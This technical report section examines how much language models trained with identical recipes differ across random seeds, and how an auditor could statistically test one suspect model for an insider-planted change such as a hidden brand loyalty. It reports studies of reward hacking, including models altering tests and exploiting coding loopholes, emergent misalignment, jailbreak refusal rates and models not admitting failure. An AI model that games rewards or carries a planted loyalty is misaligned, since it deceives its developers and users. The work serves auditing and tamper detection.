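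### Chance variation without a new seed

Repeating a run with the same seed does not guarantee the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to retrain the original 160M Pythia model with the same initial weights, data order and version of the training software. The new hardware setup split each batch differently and summed the results in a different order. This changes the rounding, and tiny discrepancies can accumulate over a long run.

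The study compared the models through subliminal learning, in which one model acquires another's trait by training on outputs that have no obvious connection to the trait. Transfer is stronger between closely related models. Transfer between the rerun and the original was only about as strong as between models with the same initial weights but different data orders. A developer therefore cannot expect to clear a suspect model by rerunning its recipe with the recorded seed and checking that the result is identical. Unless the developer also reproduces the numerical details, the rerun is better treated as another replicate.

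It is uncertain whether the weight seed or the data seed causes more of the variation between pre-trained replicates. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* compares which kinds of text contribute most and least to learning in different runs. The results were highly consistent when only the weight seed changed, and data order seemed to introduce somewhat more variation. The earlier loss measurements on a 300M model suggested that the weight seed had a slightly larger effect than data order. Both experiments had few runs.

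### Low noise floors and model size

An auditor can expect a low noise floor for average accuracy on thousands of varied questions, for predictions of common words, and for next words that the context almost determines. An insider is unlikely to plant a loyalty in any of these. A brand preference is more like the measurements that vary widely, because it concerns rare names and the training data may not determine which of two comparable products to recommend. No suite has a published noise floor for such a preference. The 20-point range on HANS and the spread in Winogender scores suggest that it could be high, but they can't be used as estimates of it.

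Larger models might be more consistent across seeds. Besides the KL results, *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares the predictions of PolyPythias models with how often each token followed a given context in the training data. At 70M parameters, replicates differed from one another more, on average, than from those frequencies. At the two larger sizes tested, they differed from one another less.

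The trend has exceptions even within this range. The only two outlier runs in the PolyPythias occurred at 410M, the largest size, and even without them, van der Wal and colleagues found the timing of training phases less consistent at that size. In fine-tuning, a larger model has also varied more than a smaller one. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that across 1,000 runs on one task, the error rate of BERT-Large had a standard deviation of 2.24 points, against 0.80 for BERT-Base.

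Evidence that larger replicates make more similar predictions stops at 410 million parameters. A model with one trillion parameters would be more than 2,000 times larger. The runs at 3B and 7B extend the evidence on benchmark scores but do not show whether larger models also agree more on narrow preferences.

There is also reason to doubt that the trend would carry over to such preferences. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that models that fitted the distribution of their training data perfectly would all be identical. Larger models fit that distribution better, so they should become more alike on text similar to it. But an auditor's questions may be unlike anything in the training data, and two models that fit the data equally well can still answer such questions differently, as the fine-tuned BERT models did on HANS.

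## How much post-training replicates differ in behaviour

How much post-training replicates differ depends strongly on the behaviour. Replicates can refuse almost exactly the same requests, yet the rate at which they admit failing a task can range from 0% to 99%. Most measurements of replicates come from researchers who retrained a model to check their own results. The models have at most 36 billion parameters and were trained on narrow data, so the figures may not hold for a frontier assistant.

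### What differs between runs

Replicates of a post-training run normally share a base model, so they start out behaving alike. Up to four sources of randomness can then make them differ: the initial values of any weights LoRA adds, the order of the training examples, the answers sampled in RL, and rounding differences, such as those between hardware set-ups.

Few studies vary all four. The seed in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek fine-tuning study set the added weights and the data order. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) varied only the data order.

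### How reinforcement learning enlarges small differences

Replicates in supervised fine-tuning all learn from the same example answers, but in RL they soon learn from different ones because each replicate generates its own. Suppose two replicates differ only by a rounding difference. When the random draw for the next word falls almost exactly on the boundary between two words, the rounding difference makes the replicates choose different words, and the rest of the answer diverges. If only one of the two answers earns a reward, the replicates receive different updates, generate their next answers from different probabilities and so move further apart.

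A habit that the reward ignores can drift during RL. RL usually scores a whole answer, so training reinforces everything in a successful one, including phrases that did not help it succeed. If the habit disappears from a model's answers altogether, even rewarding it directly cannot bring it back, because the model no longer generates examples to reinforce.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained 20 RL runs of one recipe and measured how often each model admitted failure after getting a puzzle wrong. The reward did not depend on these admissions. The standard deviation between runs rose from 6.1 percentage points at step 15 to 13.9 at step 150 and 18.5 at step 300, while the average stayed between 63% and 71%. A run's rank at step 150 poorly predicted its rank at step 300 (correlation 0.14, 95% interval −0.34 to 0.56). Chance therefore kept changing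 the runs' behaviour throughout training, rather than just widening early differences.

### Three runs of a Greek fine-tune

Kirouane and Petrocheilos used supervised fine-tuning, without RL, to train a Qwen model on about 59,000 examples of reasoning in Greek for their three-seed comparison. The model is a mixture of experts that uses about 4 billion of its 36 billion parameters for each token.

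| Measure | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 76.2 | 68.7 | 76.4 |
| Logic score | 56.2 | 35.6 | 54.0 |
| Answers without the requested final line | 10% | 41% | 3% |
| Greek share of the reasoning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Seed 43's low score accounts for nearly all of the 7.7-point range, and most of its shortfall is in logic. If the average weights the test's three subject areas equally, logic accounts for 6.9 of the 7.5 points between seeds 42 and 43.

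Kirouane and Petrocheilos trace such swings to the model's default answer. The logic questions ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements the model recognised from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model answered "unknown" instead. Its results on the other two kinds of statement did not change. A shift in a default answer could also move a brand preference by many points.

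The two researchers think the result looks more like an occasional failure, in roughly one run in three, than variation spread evenly across runs. Three runs are too few to establish that rate, because the 95% confidence interval for one failure in three runs is about 1% to 91%.

The two researchers are also cautious about the measures that seemed stable. All three models reached the maximum for Greek reasoning, so that measure had little room to vary. Reasoning length is better evidence of stability because it had no such ceiling and still varied by only 20 words. The 7.7-point range comes from one recipe and one model family, and the researchers leave open whether mixture-of-experts models vary more between seeds than ordinary ones.

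### Admitting failure after a wrong answer

Feng and colleagues ran far more replicates. Their main task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle that requires combining four numbers to reach a target. They first fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples, 135 of which ended with a report that the search had failed. They then trained it for 300 steps with GRPO, an RL method that generates several answers to each problem (here, eight) and makes the above-average ones more likely. The reward depended on solving the puzzle.

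The table gives the range across runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. The admission rate is the share of wrong answers in which the model acknowledged that it had failed.

| Model and training | Runs | Admission rate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 26–90% (18.5 points) | 34–49% (4.7 points) |
| OLMo 1B, Countdown | 20 | 7–90% (25.5) | 38–49% (3.4) |
| Qwen 1.5B, finding the shortest path through a grid | 20 | 0–99% (34.9) | 46–61% (4.4) |
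| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77% (28.1) | 15–56% (12.2) |
| Qwen 32B, Countdown, reporting requested in the prompt | 8 | 6–63% (23.8) | 30–62% (10.6) |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown, with PPO instead of GRPO | 8 | 67–81% (4.7) | 23–26% (1.3) |

In the first three rows, models of nearly equal skill differed greatly in whether they admitted failure. Among the 20 main runs, skill at solving puzzles was almost uncorrelated with honesty about failures (r = −0.03).

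Part of this spread comes from differences in wording, because the main detector searches for a fixed list of phrases, such as "unable to find". When Feng and colleagues counted a broader range of admissions, the standard deviation in the main set fell from 18.5 to 11.3 points, which is still more than twice the spread in puzzles solved. The choice of test puzzles matters less. Feng and colleagues had picked 20 puzzles on which the starting model failed and admitted it, but the admission rate still ranged from 12% to 88% on 80 others.

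The variation persists in the larger 7B and 32B models, though their puzzle-solving also varied more, which weakens the contrast. Unlike the other experiments, the 32B experiment had no fine-tuning on failure reports. After correcting its detector against blind readings of the answers, the researchers put the range at 17% to 100%.

Some settings produced much less variation. The eight runs with PPO, another RL method, stayed within 14 points of one another, although they solved fewer puzzles than the GRPO runs. Three runs of a different 1.5B Qwen model, trained on a stronger model's answers, had a spread of 7.6 points. Feng and colleagues therefore say only that RL can produce large variation and that developers should measure it.

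### Behaviours that training leaves open

A control experiment suggests that the instability has little to do with honesty itself. The researchers inserted the phrase "Thanks for the question." into a random half of the fine-tuning examples. After RL, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across 20 runs. They then repeated the experiment with a marker, A or B, at the end of every prompt, and the phrase appeared only after A. All 20 runs followed this rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300.

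A preference between two comparable products resembles the phrase without a rule. If the insider's examples always favour the company, a planted loyalty is more like the phrase with a rule, so tampered models might vary less than untampered ones. Nobody has tested this for brand preferences.

### Seeds, hardware and restored states

Feng and colleagues also separated three ways repeated runs can diverge. In the experiments above, each run had a new seed, which changed both the order of the puzzles and the random sampling of answers.

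In a second experiment, the seed stayed the same and only the way the GPU processed each batch of 32 answers changed. The GPU processed the answers one at a time, all at once or in groups of intermediate size. With exact arithmetic, all six arrangements would give the same update. Rounding made the updates slightly different, and after 300 steps the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%, while the share of puzzles solved stayed between 33% and 46%. The six admission rates have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for the 20 seeds. Six runs are too few to show that rounding causes more variation than a new seed, but rounding clearly can cause a great deal.

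Changing the GPU type had a similar effect, with admission rates of 79% on one type and 20% on another. When the researchers kept the GPU type, batch arrangement and seed the same, all five repeats matched the original exactly. Exact reruns are therefore possible, at least for small runs on a single GPU, although the attempt with the 160M Pythia model did not achieve one.

In the third experiment, the researchers restored a complete saved state from the middle of training, including the model's weights, the order of the remaining data and the state of the random number generator. They then changed only the random draws for future answers. They ran eight such tests, four of which tracked a neutral phrase instead of an admission. In the test with the widest spread, ten continuations from step 150 ended with admission rates between 11% and 88%. Across the eight tests, the standard deviation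 ranged from 7 to 27 points, with a median of 10. Replicates that share the first half of an RL run can therefore differ widely, though they probably understate the spread of complete runs.

### How the recipe and base model change the noise floor

RL often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model's probabilities, but the main runs had no such penalty. When Feng and colleagues applied one to wrong answers, the standard deviation of the admission rate fell from 18.9 to 8.9 points in the 1.5B model and from 28 to 9 points in the 7B model. Part of the reduction in the 1.5B model came from slower learning, since the standard deviation was already lower, at 13.9 points, in earlier checkpoints of the original runs that had solved as many puzzles as the penalised runs.

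If an auditor estimates the noise floor from models trained without the penalty, but the developer trains with one, the null distribution could therefore be two or three times too wide, and the auditor could miss a planted change.

The spread between seeds also depends on the base model. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) fine-tuned two small models with ten seeds for each training set. They measured how much better each model did on published test questions than on rewritten versions, since an advantage on the published questions is a possible sign that the model was trained on them. In models that had not been trained on the questions, the standard deviation of this advantage was 6.1 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.6 points for SmolLM2-360M. With ten runs of each, a difference this large between the standard deviations is very unlikely to be due to chance.

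This affected the ability to detect a planted change. Adding the test questions to the training data raised the advantage by 4.3 points in Qwen and 2.0 points in SmolLM, compared with models that had practised other arithmetic. Only the SmolLM effect was statistically clear, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.4 points, compared with −1.8 to 10.4 for Qwen.

### Refusal

Refusal seems more stable than admission of failure, at least when the training data teach refusal directly. Chang and colleagues applied the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO to one-billion-parameter base models from 75 pre-training runs, using at least two data orders for each. This post-training included safety data but no RL. Their published models are the closest existing counterpart to a post-trained multi-seed suite, although most base models have only two post-training replicates.

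They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which phrase harmful requests in ways meant to get around safety training, and recorded how often each model failed to refuse each prompt. For two models with the same base model, these rates had an average correlation of 0.984 across prompts, after correction for the randomness of individual answers. When the base models came from different pre-training seeds, the correlation was 0.811.

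Sharing a base model reduced disagreement much more here than in the MultiBERTs, where models with the same pre-training still showed most of the disagreement seen between models with different pre-training. Post-training replicates can therefore be far more alike than those results suggested. An insider who changed a model's responses to only some prompts might disturb the usual pattern without moving the average much, and comparing patterns could reveal the change.

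Replicates can correlate highly across prompts and still refuse at different average rates. If one model's rate of failing to refuse were ten points higher than another's on every prompt, the two would still correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues found that the post-training seed explained 19% of the variance in the average rate across models that also differed in pre-training data and seed.

Average rates varied more visibly in an earlier experiment that fine-tuned models without safety data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two safety-trained models on ordinary instructions, using five seeds for each of two datasets. In every case, the models complied with more unsafe requests after fine-tuning. In the most variable case, one of the five fine-tuned models complied with 73% of the requests and another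 with 82%.

Some of that nine-point spread is sampling noise. If five copies of the same model each gave one random answer to each of 440 requests, their highest and lowest scores could typically differ by up to about 4.6 points. The nine-point spread is also the largest among many comparisons, so it overstates the usual spread.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three recipes with an 8-billion-parameter model. The largest difference between seeds of the same recipe was 2.3 points for unsafe answers and 8 points for refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Two seeds per recipe are too few to show much about the shape of either distribution.

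### Reward hacking and emergent misalignment

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task, for instance by altering the tests that check a program. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 RL runs on coding problems with deliberate loopholes, using models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Runs of the same recipe differed in the training step at which at least half of the model's answers exploited a loophole.

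For each of eight recipes, ten replicates were trained and repeatedly split into two groups of five. The two groups' median steps differed by 23.5% on average. If the steps followed a bell curve, this would correspond to a standard deviation of very roughly 40% of the median.

The researchers also built a simulator of the feedback loop in RL. It samples a behaviour according to the model's current tendencies, then updates those tendencies based on the result. With data from ten runs of the smaller model, the simulator's predictions for the larger one were off by 11.3%, about half the error from using five real runs. Simulated runs of the same recipe differ only in their random draws, so the simulator's success supports the view that sampled answers alone can make runs diverge.

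Replicate RL runs can find a loophole at different steps, and exploitation can spread quickly once a run finds it. If a developer stops every run at the same step, the models may fall into two distinct groups, with some exploiting the loophole in most answers and others hardly at all.

There is less evidence on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models on 13 datasets but uses only one seed for each of the 104 combinations, so its error bars don't include variation between training runs.

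Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach different end points by changing the learning schedule, but found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This is weak evidence against distinct groups of outcomes, because they changed the recipe instead of repeating it with new seeds. Multi-seed figures for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts, also seem to be scarce.

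### Bell curves and failed runs

A test based on the standard deviation works best if results from genuine replicates roughly follow a normal distribution. The admission rates of the 20 main Countdown runs are roughly compatible with one. They averaged 62.8%, with the lowest 2.0 standard deviations below the mean and the highest 1.5 above it, which is ordinary for a sample of that size.

Across the shortest-path runs, the rate at which models admitted failure had a standard deviation of 34.9 percentage points. Rates spread evenly between 0% and 100% would have a standard deviation of 28.9 points, so the runs must have clustered towards the two ends, with some models admitting failure in most cases and others almost never. An average rate near the middle would poorly describe a typical replicate.

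Supervised fine-tuning can also split replicates into separate groups. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained RoBERTa-large, an older model similar to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation across seeds, which they call "variance" although their formula is for a standard deviation, was only 0.07 points on a task with duplicate questions but 18.2 points on RTE, where the model judges whether one text implies another.

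The average score on RTE was 69.6%. Three successful runs at about 84.5% and two failed runs at about 47%, slightly worse than guessing, would give almost exactly this average and the reported standard deviation. The published averages are not enough to confirm that this happened, but five runs with similar scores could not have produced such a large standard deviation.

Zhou and colleagues also compared individual answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.24 points, yet two replicates gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. The figures they report for MRPC, a paraphrase task and their most striking example of stable accuracy with unstable answers, cannot be right. They give an average accuracy of 90% and say that two runs were both correct on only 52% of items, but two models with 90% accuracy must both be correct on at least 80%.

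Occasional failures are easy to miss with few replicates. If one honest run in ten fails, a set of five will contain no failures 59% of the time. A suspect model that came from an honest but failed run would then look abnormal compared with that set.

A developer's quality check would catch only some of these failures. The developer would probably notice that the Greek model from seed 43 omitted the requested final line in 41% of its answers, and would not release it. A check on puzzle-solving would not catch the Countdown models that rarely admitted failure, because they solved about as many puzzles as the others. Such models could reach users even though nobody had tampered with them, so the null distribution has to include them.

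## Turning a set of replicates into a statistical test

Comparing two training recipes and judging a single suspect model require different calculations. Researchers who compare recipes train several models with each and ask whether the averages differ. An auditor usually has one suspect model and asks whether the recipe behind the replicates could plausibly have produced it. The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues published with the MultiBERTs, is designed for multi-seed suites, but it compares recipes.

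### How the Multi-Bootstrap works

The method starts from a table with one row for each test item and one column for each replicate. If 25 replicates answered the 1,000 product pairs of the invented case, the table would have 25,000 cells, each recording whether a model chose the company's product. The average of all cells estimates how often models from this recipe favour the company. To find out how far off the estimate could be, the researcher repeats these steps, for instance 1,000 times:

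1. Draw 25 replicates at random from the 25, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw 1,000 items from the 1,000 in the same way.
3. Calculate the score of each drawn replicate on the drawn items, and average these scores.

The spread of the 1,000 averages approximates the error of the original estimate, including error from both seeds and items. If the researcher has fine-tuned each pre-trained model several times, step 3 also averages over the fine-tuned versions of each model.

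The method draws replicates and items separately because the cells are not independent. One replicate's answers may favour the company across hundreds of items. If the replicates' rates have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of 25 replicates has a standard error of 0.8 points from the seeds alone. Drawing single cells would treat the table as 25,000 independent answers and give a standard error of 0.3 points.

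Sellam and colleagues prove that the approximation becomes accurate as the numbers of seeds and items both grow. Their proof covers scores that are averages over items, such as accuracy, and they conjecture that the method works for many other measures.

With few seeds, the Multi-Bootstrap can produce p-values that are far too small. Suppose a researcher trains two models with each of two recipes, and both models from one recipe score higher than both from the other. Every resample of the seeds keeps that order, so if the test items add little uncertainty, the p-value is zero. Yet if all four models came from a single recipe and were split at random into two pairs, both models in one pair would outscore both in the other one time in three.

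### Paired, unpaired and fixed-baseline designs

The Multi-Bootstrap has three versions. In a paired design, every model from one recipe has a counterpart from the other that started from the same pre-trained model. The researcher draws the same seeds and items for both groups and records the difference between their averages. In an unpaired design, the groups share the items but not the seeds, so the researcher draws seeds for each group independently. In a fixed-baseline design, the researcher compares one group with a single number, such as human performance or the score of one published model.

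Sellam and colleagues used the paired and unpaired versions to test whether counterfactual data augmentation reduces gender bias. This method swaps male and female pronouns in the training text to weaken the link between pronouns and occupations. They trained each of the 25 MultiBERTs for another 50,000 steps on the altered text, then compared each model's Winogender bias score before and after. The score fell by 0.162 on average, while accuracy hardly changed. The p-value was 0.001, which means that about one of the 1,000 resamples showed an increase in bias instead.

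They also trained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text. These had a bias score 0.064 lower than the models with extra training, but the unpaired comparison gave a p-value of 0.132. When they resampled only the seeds and kept the 60 occupations fixed, the p-value fell to 0.005. When they resampled only the occupations, it was 0.053.

If the errors are normally distributed, these p-values imply a standard error of about 0.027 from the seeds and 0.041 from the occupations. Training more models would therefore have reduced the uncertainty less than adding occupations.

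Sellam and colleagues warn that ignoring either source of uncertainty can lead to overconfident conclusions. This is true for a claim about gender bias in general, because the 60 occupations are only a sample of those the test could have used. But a researcher who only wants to know whether two recipes produce different answers to these questions can treat the items as fixed. An audit for tampering is closer to this second case.

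If an investigator finds a suspicious batch of training data, the developer could train several models with it and several without to learn what it does. The Multi-Bootstrap would suit that comparison. In the unpaired design, it does not suit a single suspect model, because resampling a group of one returns the same model every time, which amounts to assuming that its recipe produces no variation between training runs.

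The fixed-baseline design can test a single model, but its interval can mislead an auditor. Sellam and colleagues used it to test the original BERT's shortfall on SQuAD, and found that the MultiBERTs scored 1.9 to 2.9 points higher on version 2.0 (95% interval, p < 0.001). This interval is for the new recipe's average, not the range in which one more model would fall. Adding replicates narrows the interval but doesn't reduce the spread among individual models. With 25 replicates, a 95% interval for the average extends only about 0.4 standard deviations either way, so about two in three models trained with the recipe would fall outside it.

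The error bars in many fine-tuning studies show uncertainty in the average across seeds. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), for example, calculates its 95% intervals from five fine-tuning seeds. Such an interval extends 1.2 standard deviations either side of the average. It would have to extend 3.0 standard deviations to cover a sixth model from the same recipe 95% of the time.

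### Ranking the suspect model among the replicates

The simplest test for one suspect model uses only the order of the scores. Suppose that the suspect and k replicates have answered the same questions, and that nobody tampered with the suspect. The k + 1 models are then exchangeable, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. The chance that the suspect has it is 1/(k + 1). In general, the one-sided p-value is

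p = (1 + number of replicates that score at least as high as the suspect) / (k + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the suspect itself. Statisticians call the resulting fraction a conformal p-value, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that it amounts to a permutation test, which compares the observed arrangement of labels with all the others that were equally likely. *ConfHit* (2026) derives the same formula and notes that exchangeability is enough, so the scores need not be independent or follow a bell curve.

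With k replicates, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(k + 1). The minimum is 0.25 with three replicates and 0.09 with ten, so one of the main PolyPythias sets could never yield a significant result at the usual 5% level. An auditor who accepts one false positive in 20 needs at least 19 replicates, and with exactly 19 can flag the suspect model only if it scores above all of them. Testing for unusually low scores as well doubles the p-value and raises the minimum to 39 replicates.

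The rank test and the fixed-baseline Multi-Bootstrap can give very different p-values for the same data. The original BERT scored below all 25 MultiBERTs on SQuAD, so its one-sided rank p-value is 1/26, or 0.038, while the Multi-Bootstrap gives a p-value below 0.001. The Multi-Bootstrap result is evidence that the recipe's average score differs from the original BERT's, but only the rank test tests whether the recipe could have produced that model.

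The choice of questions cannot cause extra false positives in the rank test, since every model answers the same ones. It does affect the test's power, because a questionnaire with few or irrelevant items may leave a tampered model in the middle of the ranking.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that the false-positive rate is guaranteed only on average over all the reference sets an analyst might draw. An auditor has only one set, and if its 19 replicates happen to score close together, the highest score is a low threshold that more than 5% of honest models will exceed. About one in seven sets of 19 replicates would give a false-positive rate above 10%.

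This matters most to a developer that keeps one set of replicates and tests many models against it. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that hold for most individual reference sets but have less power. If the threshold is set at the highest of k replicates, the chance that the false-positive rate exceeds 5% is 0.95 to the power k, which drops below 10% only at 45 replicates.

Models tested against the same replicates also have correlated p-values, because an unusually low threshold affects all of them. Fisher's method, a common way to combine p-values into one, assumes that they are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that with large numbers of both models and replicates, and three tested models per replicate, the method's false-positive rate would be 20.5% instead of 5%. With a handful of suspect models and 19 replicates, the rate would be much closer to 5%.

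All of this assumes that none of the replicates contain the planted change. If some do, the test generally becomes too conservative, as *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows for outliers in a reference set.

### A prediction interval for one more model

With fewer than 19 replicates, an auditor has to assume a shape for the distribution, usually a normal curve with standard deviation σ. If the suspect model differs from the k replicates only in its seed, that seed contributes a variance of σ² to the difference between the model and the replicates' average, and the error in the average contributes σ²/k. The difference therefore has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/k).

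The auditor doesn't know σ and has to substitute s, the standard deviation of the k replicates. Because s is sometimes much too small, the interval has to be wider than a bell curve alone would suggest. The t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom supplies the correction, and the 95% prediction interval is

mean ± t(k − 1) × s × √(1 + 1/k)

The table compares the two tests. Its last column applies the interval to the Winogender scores, assuming a standard deviation of 0.11, the value across the MultiBERTs, for every number of replicates.

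| Replicates | Smallest one-sided p-value in the rank test | 95% prediction interval | Winogender example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | mean ± 5.0 s | ± 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.17 | mean ± 3.0 s | ± 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.09 | mean ± 2.4 s | ± 0.26 |
| 19 | 0.05 | mean ± 2.2 s | ± 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.04 | mean ± 2.1 s | ± 0.23 |

The scores of all 25 models average 0.45, and an honest model should score between 0.22 and 0.68. Each of the 25 scores is an average over five classifiers, so the auditor would also have to train five classifiers on the suspect model. A score from a single classifier would vary more and fall outside the interval too often.

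This interval is wide compared with the effect of the altered training text. The extra training lowered the bias score by 0.162, or about 1.5 standard deviations. If models with the extra training varied as much as the originals, an auditor who tested just one of them would find its score outside the interval only a little over a quarter of the time. Sellam and colleagues found a clear change when they compared 25 models before and after the extra training.

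Three replicates give an interval too wide to be much use. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's Greek fine-tunes averaged 73.8 with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so a fourth model could score anywhere from 52 to 96 without looking abnormal.

The interval can also be far too narrow if the scores don't follow a bell curve. Suppose Kirouane and Petrocheilos had trained only the two models that scored 76.2 and 76.4. Even with the large correction for having only two runs, the interval would have been 74.1 to 78.5, and their third model, at 68.7, would have looked tampered with. This example is chosen with hindsight, but it shows the risk when most runs agree closely and a few fail.

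When rates are near 0% or 100%, the interval can extend past those limits. For the admission rates in Feng and colleagues' 20 main Countdown runs, it reaches 102%, so it could never flag a model for admitting failure too often. The rank test doesn't have this problem.

### How many replicates a single-model audit needs

The invented case shows how much extra replicates increase power. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier power calculation, including the planted shift of six points and the 5% false-positive rate, except that the width of the bell curve is no longer assumed to be known. The last row repeats the earlier result for comparison. The figures are approximate.

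| Test | Replicates | Power if replicates vary by 2 points | Power if they vary by 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper prediction limit | 3 | 53% | 23% |
| Upper prediction limit | 5 | 73% | 31% |
| Upper prediction limit | 10 | 84% | 37% |
| Upper prediction limit | 19 | 88% | 41% |
| Rank test | 19 | 85% | 38% |
| Spread known exactly | Unlimited | 91% | 44% |

Going from three replicates to ten raises power considerably. Further replicates add little, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the suspect's own seed. If honest models vary by 4 points, power cannot exceed 44% with any number of replicates. To do better, the auditor would need a measurement that varies less from seed to seed or responds more strongly to the planted data.

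With 19 replicates, the rank test has only about three percentage points less power than the prediction limit. That small loss is worth accepting to avoid assuming a normal distribution, especially for behaviours that sometimes split replicates into groups. With ten or fewer replicates, the rank test cannot reach the 5% level, so the auditor has to assume a normal distribution without enough runs to check it.

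### Testing many behaviours at once

An auditor who doesn't know what an insider planted will want to test many behaviours. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. For 100 behaviours and a 5% limit on the chance of any false alarm, a result is significant only if its p-value is 0.0005 or lower. The rank test needs at least 1,999 replicates to produce a p-value that low.

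Other standard corrections do not solve the problem. Holm's method relaxes the threshold after each significant result, but its first threshold is the same as Bonferroni's. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard way to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. Under this procedure, ten behaviours that all had the lowest possible p-value would pass together only with at least 199 replicates. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure works for many models tested against one reference set, but their proof does not cover many behaviours of one model.

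Studies that compare two groups of runs can more easily get results that stay significant after correction for multiple testing. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of RL with random rewards, applies Holm's correction within each of seven families of up to 150 tests, and also across all 290 tests. Some of its comparisons use 32 pairs of seeds, and swapping the labels within pairs gives more than four billion arrangements, so p-values can be extremely small. Comparing a single suspect with k replicates allows only k + 1 arrangements, which limits how small the p-value can be.

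The prediction interval has no minimum p-value, so the auditor could widen it. With 19 replicates and 100 behaviours, the suspect would have to score 4.0 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.8 for a single behaviour. In the more favourable version of the invented case, power would fall from 88% to roughly 20%. The calculation would also depend on the shape of the distribution's far tail, and 19 runs provide no evidence about that shape.

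Some studies do not correct for multiple comparisons, which can be reasonable when the claim is about a broad pattern. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* tests whether traits pass between models across many animals, people and other entities, and does not correct for their number. It claims that transmission occurs broadly, and warns readers not to treat the interval for any one entity as a separate significance test. An auditor who accuses a developer's model of favouring one company cannot use this justification, because the accusation is about a single entity.

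### One summary distance

The auditor can reduce the 100 behaviours to one number that measures how unusual a model is overall, and apply the rank test to that number. This takes 19 replicates instead of 1,999. The procedure could run as follows:

1. Before testing the suspect, fix the list of behaviours and the formula for the distance.
2. For each of the 20 models in turn, calculate the average and standard deviation of the other 19 on every behaviour.
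3. Express the model's result on each behaviour in standard deviations from that average, then square the 100 values and add them up.
4. Rank the suspect's total among the 20 totals.

If the auditor chose the formula after seeing the results, the multiple-comparisons problem would return, because some formula will make almost any model look unusual.

The calculation must also treat all 20 models alike. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states this condition formally: rearranging the reference and test points must not change the scores. The natural shortcut of measuring every model's distance from the average of the 19 replicates breaks this rule, because each replicate helps to set the average and therefore lies closer to it than it would if it were left out, as the suspect is. With 100 unrelated behaviours, this shortcut would flag about one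 honest model in six instead of one in 20.

Bates and colleagues avoid the problem differently, by using one part of the reference data to construct the score and the rest to calibrate it. That allows elaborate scores, such as those from a machine-learning classifier, but the auditor would need replicates beyond the 19 used for the ranking.

The summary's main drawback is that it is less sensitive to a change in a single behaviour. Suppose the planted data shift the preference for one company by three standard deviations and leave the other 99 behaviours unchanged. Ordinary variation in those 99 would largely hide the shift, so the summary would flag the model only about 15% of the time, compared with 85% for a test of that preference alone. Small shifts across many behaviours would be easier to detect with the summary than with separate tests.

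Related behaviours can also dominate the total, for example if 40 of the 100 questions measure roughly the same thing. Correcting for this would require estimating all 4,950 pairwise correlations between behaviours, and 20 models are far too few for that.

A high total also doesn't show what changed. The auditor can look at which behaviours contributed most, but has no statistical guarantee about any of them. An auditor who already suspects a preference for a particular company could test for it separately, allotting half of the 5% false-positive rate to that test and half to the test of the total. Each test would then need a p-value of at most 0.025, which requires at least 39 replicates.

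### Comparing two groups of runs

If the developer can train several models with each of two recipes, the number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference and the spread between seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use the standard formula for the number of runs n in each group:

n ≥ 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided false-positive rate of 5%, and 1.28 to a power of 90%. With their standard deviation of 4.4 points, the formula gives the run counts already mentioned: 11 per group for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 per group for 3.2 points. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs.

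For a planted shift of six points in the invented example, the formula gives 10 runs per group if the standard deviation across models is 4 points, and three if it is 2. The formula underestimates the number of runs needed for such small groups because it treats the standard deviation as known. In the 2-point case, three runs per group would give power nearer 80%, and reaching 90% would take four.

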